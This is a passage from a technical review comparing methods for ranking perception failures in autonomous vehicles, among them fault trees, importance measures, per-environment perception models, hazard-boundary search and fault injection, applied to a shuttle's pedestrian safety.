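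|---|---|---|---|
| Fog is present | 0.01 | 0.01 | 99.99% |
| One channel misses, given fog | 0.1 | 0.001 | 99.99% |
| One channel misses, given clear weather | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

Excluding fog from the ODD would cut the joint miss rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. If fog stays in the ODD, reducing one channel's miss rate tenfold in clear weather would lower the joint rate by only about 0.01%, while the same reduction in fog would lower it by about 90%.

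A miss in fog matters about ten times as much as a miss in clear weather by Birnbaum importance, but about 10,000 times as much by Fussell-Vesely importance. Birnbaum importance is more useful for judging what would happen if a failure became more likely. For example, if a dirty lens raised one channel's clear-weather miss rate to one in ten, the joint rate would rise by about 10%, even though the Fussell-Vesely importance of a clear-weather miss is tiny.

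These results assume that there are only two kinds of weather, that the channels miss independently within each, and that the miss rates are known exactly. They also treat every joint miss as equally harmful. The 10,000-fold figure further assumes that the shuttle never drives in fog. If it stopped in time in only 78% of encounters with fog, as in the earlier example of degradation detection, the joint miss rate would fall by a factor of about 4.5. Even at 99%, the factor would be about 100, so most of the theoretical benefit depends on keeping the shuttle out of fog almost perfectly.

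### Passing a safety target down to a detector

Analysts can also use a fault tree from the top down, dividing an acceptable failure rate among the system's parts. Pai (2025) does this in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for a system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. A camera takes pictures, a neural network checks each one for the sign, and a simple rule determines whether to confirm the detection.

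A malfunction of the warning counts as minor because the pilots are also watching for signs, so the target is at most one malfunction per 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this target among the parts, allows for an average of two signs per flight, and so limits the chance of failing to confirm a sign to 2 in 10,000.

The aircraft's speed and braking distance leave time for 12 images. The rule confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, in any order, so the system fails if the network misses it in 7 or more. If each image has the same miss probability $p$ and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

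$$P(\text{fail})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

The failure probability reaches the limit when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10% of images, which gives a failure probability of about 0.00005, a quarter of the limit. If the rule needed only 5 detections, the network could miss the sign in up to 17.7% of images. But the system would also be more likely to confirm signs that aren't there, and Pai leaves false detections to later work.

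A network with a 10% miss rate can meet a limit of 0.02% if its misses are independent from one image to the next. That assumption is unrealistic for consecutive images from a moving camera. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network misses the sign in either all 12 images or none, the system fails 10% of the time, which is 500 times the limit.

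Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting the requirement, as long as nobody uses it to verify that the system meets the limit. The 10% figure is therefore a useful design target but weak evidence of safety. Developers still need to test complete approaches to signs, and would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure to support the limit with 95% confidence.

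### From missed hazards to accidents

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, work in the other direction, from perception failures to accidents. In their model, a car switches at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is travelling faster or slower than 15 metres per second, and whether it is braking for a hazard. The rates at which it changes state come from recordings of human drivers.

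Accidents can happen only in the four braking states. When the car enters one, perception may detect the hazard at once, or detect it late after first missing it. The driving policy, the software that chooses the car's response, may also fail. The researchers vary one kind of failure at a time and calculate the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of continuous driving.

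When perception overlooked one hazard in 1,000 in all four driving states, the probability of a serious accident was about 0.1%, and the probability of a minor one was about 0.12%. The researchers then let perception fail in only one state at a time. Based on the results, they recommend improving perception first for fast driving between intersections, then for fast driving at intersections, slow driving at intersections, and finally slow driving between them.

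This order would not suit the shuttle. The model counts every accident below 15 metres per second (54 km/h) as minor, on the assumption that all accidents are between four-wheeled vehicles. It would therefore count any accident the shuttle caused as minor, even if the shuttle hit a pedestrian.

Failures of the driving policy raised the probability of a serious accident more than perception failures did. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of $10^{-5}$, that probability was 1.2%. Popov and colleagues describe this level as two orders of magnitude higher than the 0.1% in the worst perception experiment, but it is only 12 times as high. They also point out that the two inputs can't be compared directly, because the perception figure is a probability per hazard and the policy figure is a rate over time. The result is a reason to examine the driving policy closely, but it doesn't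 show that perception matters less in general.

Some of the most influential inputs also had no supporting data, including how often a late detection leads to an accident. Popov and colleagues varied these inputs to see how much the result changed. Under their assumptions, how late a detection came had almost no effect. That may be realistic for a car following another at a safe distance, but it can't be true when someone steps into the road half a second ahead of the car.

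### A separate perception model for each environment

Averaging over conditions can hide which ones make perception errors dangerous. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* by building a separate model of perception for each environment and combining it with a model of how the vehicle moves.

Their main example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline of a taxiway. The researchers divide the possible positions and headings into 15 states and add an error state for straying too far. For each state $s$ and environment $e$, test images show how often the network reports each possible estimate $y$. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step is then

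$$P_e(s\to s')=\sum_y \alpha_e(y\mid s)\,[f(s,g(y))=s']$$

Here $\alpha_e(y\mid s)$ is the share of images that produce the estimate $y$, $g(y)$ is the steering command for that estimate, and $f$ gives the aircraft's next state. The bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Repeating the step many times gives the probability of reaching the error state.

The table shows this probability after two 20-step periods. The aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

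| Lighting | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% |

A single model built from all the images would overstate the danger of a bright taxiway tenfold and understate that of a dark one by almost half. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones, so its error rate was about five times as high in the dark. The probability of straying was 18 times as high. An aircraft can recover from an occasional wrong estimate, but several in a row can push it off course.

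Darkness did slightly more harm when it came first, probably because the aircraft was already off-centre when the light improved. In another test, an aircraft that most likely started at the far right had a 21.5% chance of straying even in continuous bright light.

Watson and colleagues also modelled a small simulated race car with lidar. The worst-case probability of failure was 33.8% for four left turns in a row, 6.9% for four right turns and zero for four straight sections. With perfect perception, the car could complete every kind of section, so the failures came from perception errors. An overall accuracy score for the lidar network would not have shown the problem with left turns.

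The researchers advise against taking these probabilities too literally, because the models are highly simplified. The method also assumes that errors depend only on the environment and the aircraft's current state. If a patch of faded paint caused the same wrong estimate ten times in a row, the model would treat the estimates as ten independent errors and probably underestimate the danger.

### Searching for the hazard boundary

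Engineers can start by asking which errors the rest of the vehicle can tolerate, rather than which errors a particular detector makes. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes a hazard boundary, which separates tolerable from dangerous combinations of a driving scenario and a component's behaviour. For example, a car that mistakes an animal on the road for a pedestrian may still stop safely, so this error would be tolerable.

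The boundary is blurred because nearly identical simulations can end differently. Sharifi and colleagues therefore call a region unsafe if more than a chosen share of its simulations break a safety rule. They chose 10%, and their rule was to stay at least 1.5 metres behind the vehicle in front.

They tested Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The search kept two separate collections, one of scenarios and one of false detector outputs, such as a nonexistent car drifting across the picture. It went through these steps:

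1. Pair scenarios with detector outputs and simulate each pair.
2. Estimate the share of unsafe results among similar pairs, with a confidence interval.
3. Give the best scores to pairs whose whole interval lies close to 10%.
4. Recombine and alter the best members of each collection, and repeat.

A pair's score is the distance from 10% to the farther end of the interval, divided by 0.9 so that it lies between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better. For example, if the interval runs from 8% to 14%, the score is $0.04/0.9$, or about 0.04.

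Each method had ten runs of about 1,300 simulations. The new search found an average of 57.5 clearly different pairs with a score below 0.1, compared with 18.8 for a standard genetic algorithm and 0.5 for random search. Below 0.03, the genetic algorithm found a few and the new search found none. No method found any below 0.01, probably because such a narrow interval would require more than 4,000 simulations of similar pairs, over three times as many as each run allowed.

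Because the boundary doesn't depend on one network, it could still be useful after developers retrain the detector. A monitor could check for outputs that approach the boundary. But the search doesn't show how often a real detector would produce those outputs, and some may never occur. This is harmless for monitoring, as Sharifi and colleagues argue, because the monitor would never receive the outputs that don't occur, but it is a problem for anyone using the results to decide what to fix first.

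The test covered one driving system, one simulator and one rule about following distance. A boundary based on pedestrians would be more useful for the shuttle, and its shape could be quite different.

### Injecting faults into the whole driving system

DriveFI, which predates the tool Tian and colleagues used on Apollo, also searches for the faults that do the most harm. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used it on driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu.

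DriveFI measures danger by the safety potential:

$$\delta=d_{\text{safe}}-d_{\text{stop}}$$

Here $d_{\text{safe}}$ is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is its stopping distance. The car is safe while $\delta$ is positive both ahead and to the side. Dividing the forward $\delta$ by the car's speed gives the spare time mentioned at the start of this section.

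Simulating all 98,400 candidate faults in every scene would have taken 615 days. DriveFI instead used a Bayesian network, whose arrows follow the software's architecture, to predict which faults would reduce a positive $\delta$ to zero or less. It selected 561 faults in under four hours, and 460 of them caused a hazard when injected. All 460 belonged to 68 of the 7,200 scenes, less than 1%.

In one example, another car changed lanes in front of the test car on a highway, which cut the test car's safety potential from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed. The same fault a few seconds earlier might have done no harm, which a ranking of faults without the scenes in which they occur would not show.

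About 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no safety hazards. Jha and colleagues explain that the software recalculates its commands many times a second and smooths out sudden changes, and that most scenes leave the car plenty of room. The comparison probably overstates DriveFI's advantage, because many of the random faults changed a single bit in the processor, whereas the selected faults set software variables to extreme values. The comparison still shows that random testing can easily miss the few moments when a fault is dangerous.

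In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) corrupted the information that perception passes to the planner, without altering the sensors. They ran 18,356 simulations of vehicles crossing an intersection without traffic lights, about half with injected errors. Missed detections, blind regions, nonexistent objects, late data and drifting angles all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Drifting positions brought vehicles closer together but didn't significantly raise those odds. The simulations covered only one type of intersection, and a drifting position might well be among the worst errors on a narrow road.

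### When the rankings conflict

The methods agree that the effect of an error depends on the situation, but they don't rank the same things.

| Method | What comes out on top | What the ranking leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk priority number | Failures with high ranks for severity, occurrence and detection | The real size of the differences between ranks |
| Birnbaum importance | Events that would change the failure probability most | How often they occur |
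| Fussell-Vesely importance | Events involved in most of the expected failures | Anything missing from the fault tree |
| Fault tree with a target (Pai) | Components that exceed their share of the target | Runs of related misses |
| Braking-state model (Popov and colleagues) | Driving states where misses add the most accidents | Pedestrians and cyclists |
| Models per environment (Watson and colleagues) | Environments and manoeuvres that most often end in failure | Errors that persist for reasons outside the model |
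| Hazard boundary (Sharifi and colleagues) | Behaviour close to the edge of what the vehicle tolerates | How often a real detector behaves that way |
| Fault injection (Jha and colleagues) | Faults that remove the safety margin in a particular scene | How often the fault and the scene coincide |

Rankings of failure points disagree most between methods based on frequency and methods based on the worst case. Suppose a frozen camera image causes a crash only if it occurs while a child runs out from behind a van. Fault injection could rank the frozen image first, even though its Fussell-Vesely importance could be close to zero because the two events so rarely coincide.

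Tables of single failures can also conflict with fault trees. In the fog example, one channel misses a pedestrian in fog in 0.1% of all encounters and in clear weather in about 0.01%. An FMEA that lists each channel's misses separately would show a tenfold difference, which might be only one or two ranks. But fog accounts for about 10,000 times as many joint misses as clear weather.

Ranking failure points by detection score can give yet another order. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, misalignment between camera and lidar barely lowered the scores on nuScenes, so it would rank near the bottom. In the Apollo driving tests by Tian and colleagues, the search nearly always found a harmful way to tilt the lidar. These results don't contradict each other, because the systems and the size of the errors differed. But the driving tests are the better guide to harm, at least for a vehicle with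 similar software.

Studies disagree about whether planning or perception matters more for safety, partly because they held different things fixed. Popov and colleagues found that the driving policy mattered more, but they used perception failure rates that they call very optimistic. Watson and colleagues kept the controller the same and found that darkness made failure much more likely. A team with a weak night-time detector would learn little from Popov and colleagues' result until it put its own miss rates into their model.

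For the shuttle, it would be most sensible to rank failure points by expected harm, where the data allow it. The team would multiply how often a condition occurs by the chance that a miss lasts longer than the spare time and by the severity of the collision. Pedestrian injuries would need their own severity rating, because a model of car-to-car crashes would label them "minor".

Fault injection and boundary searches would find dangerous cases that nobody had listed, but usually wouldn't show how often they occur. The team can adopt an easy remedy, such as slowing down beside parked vans, without knowing how often the case occurs. It would be worth counting how often the vans are there before adding a new sensor.
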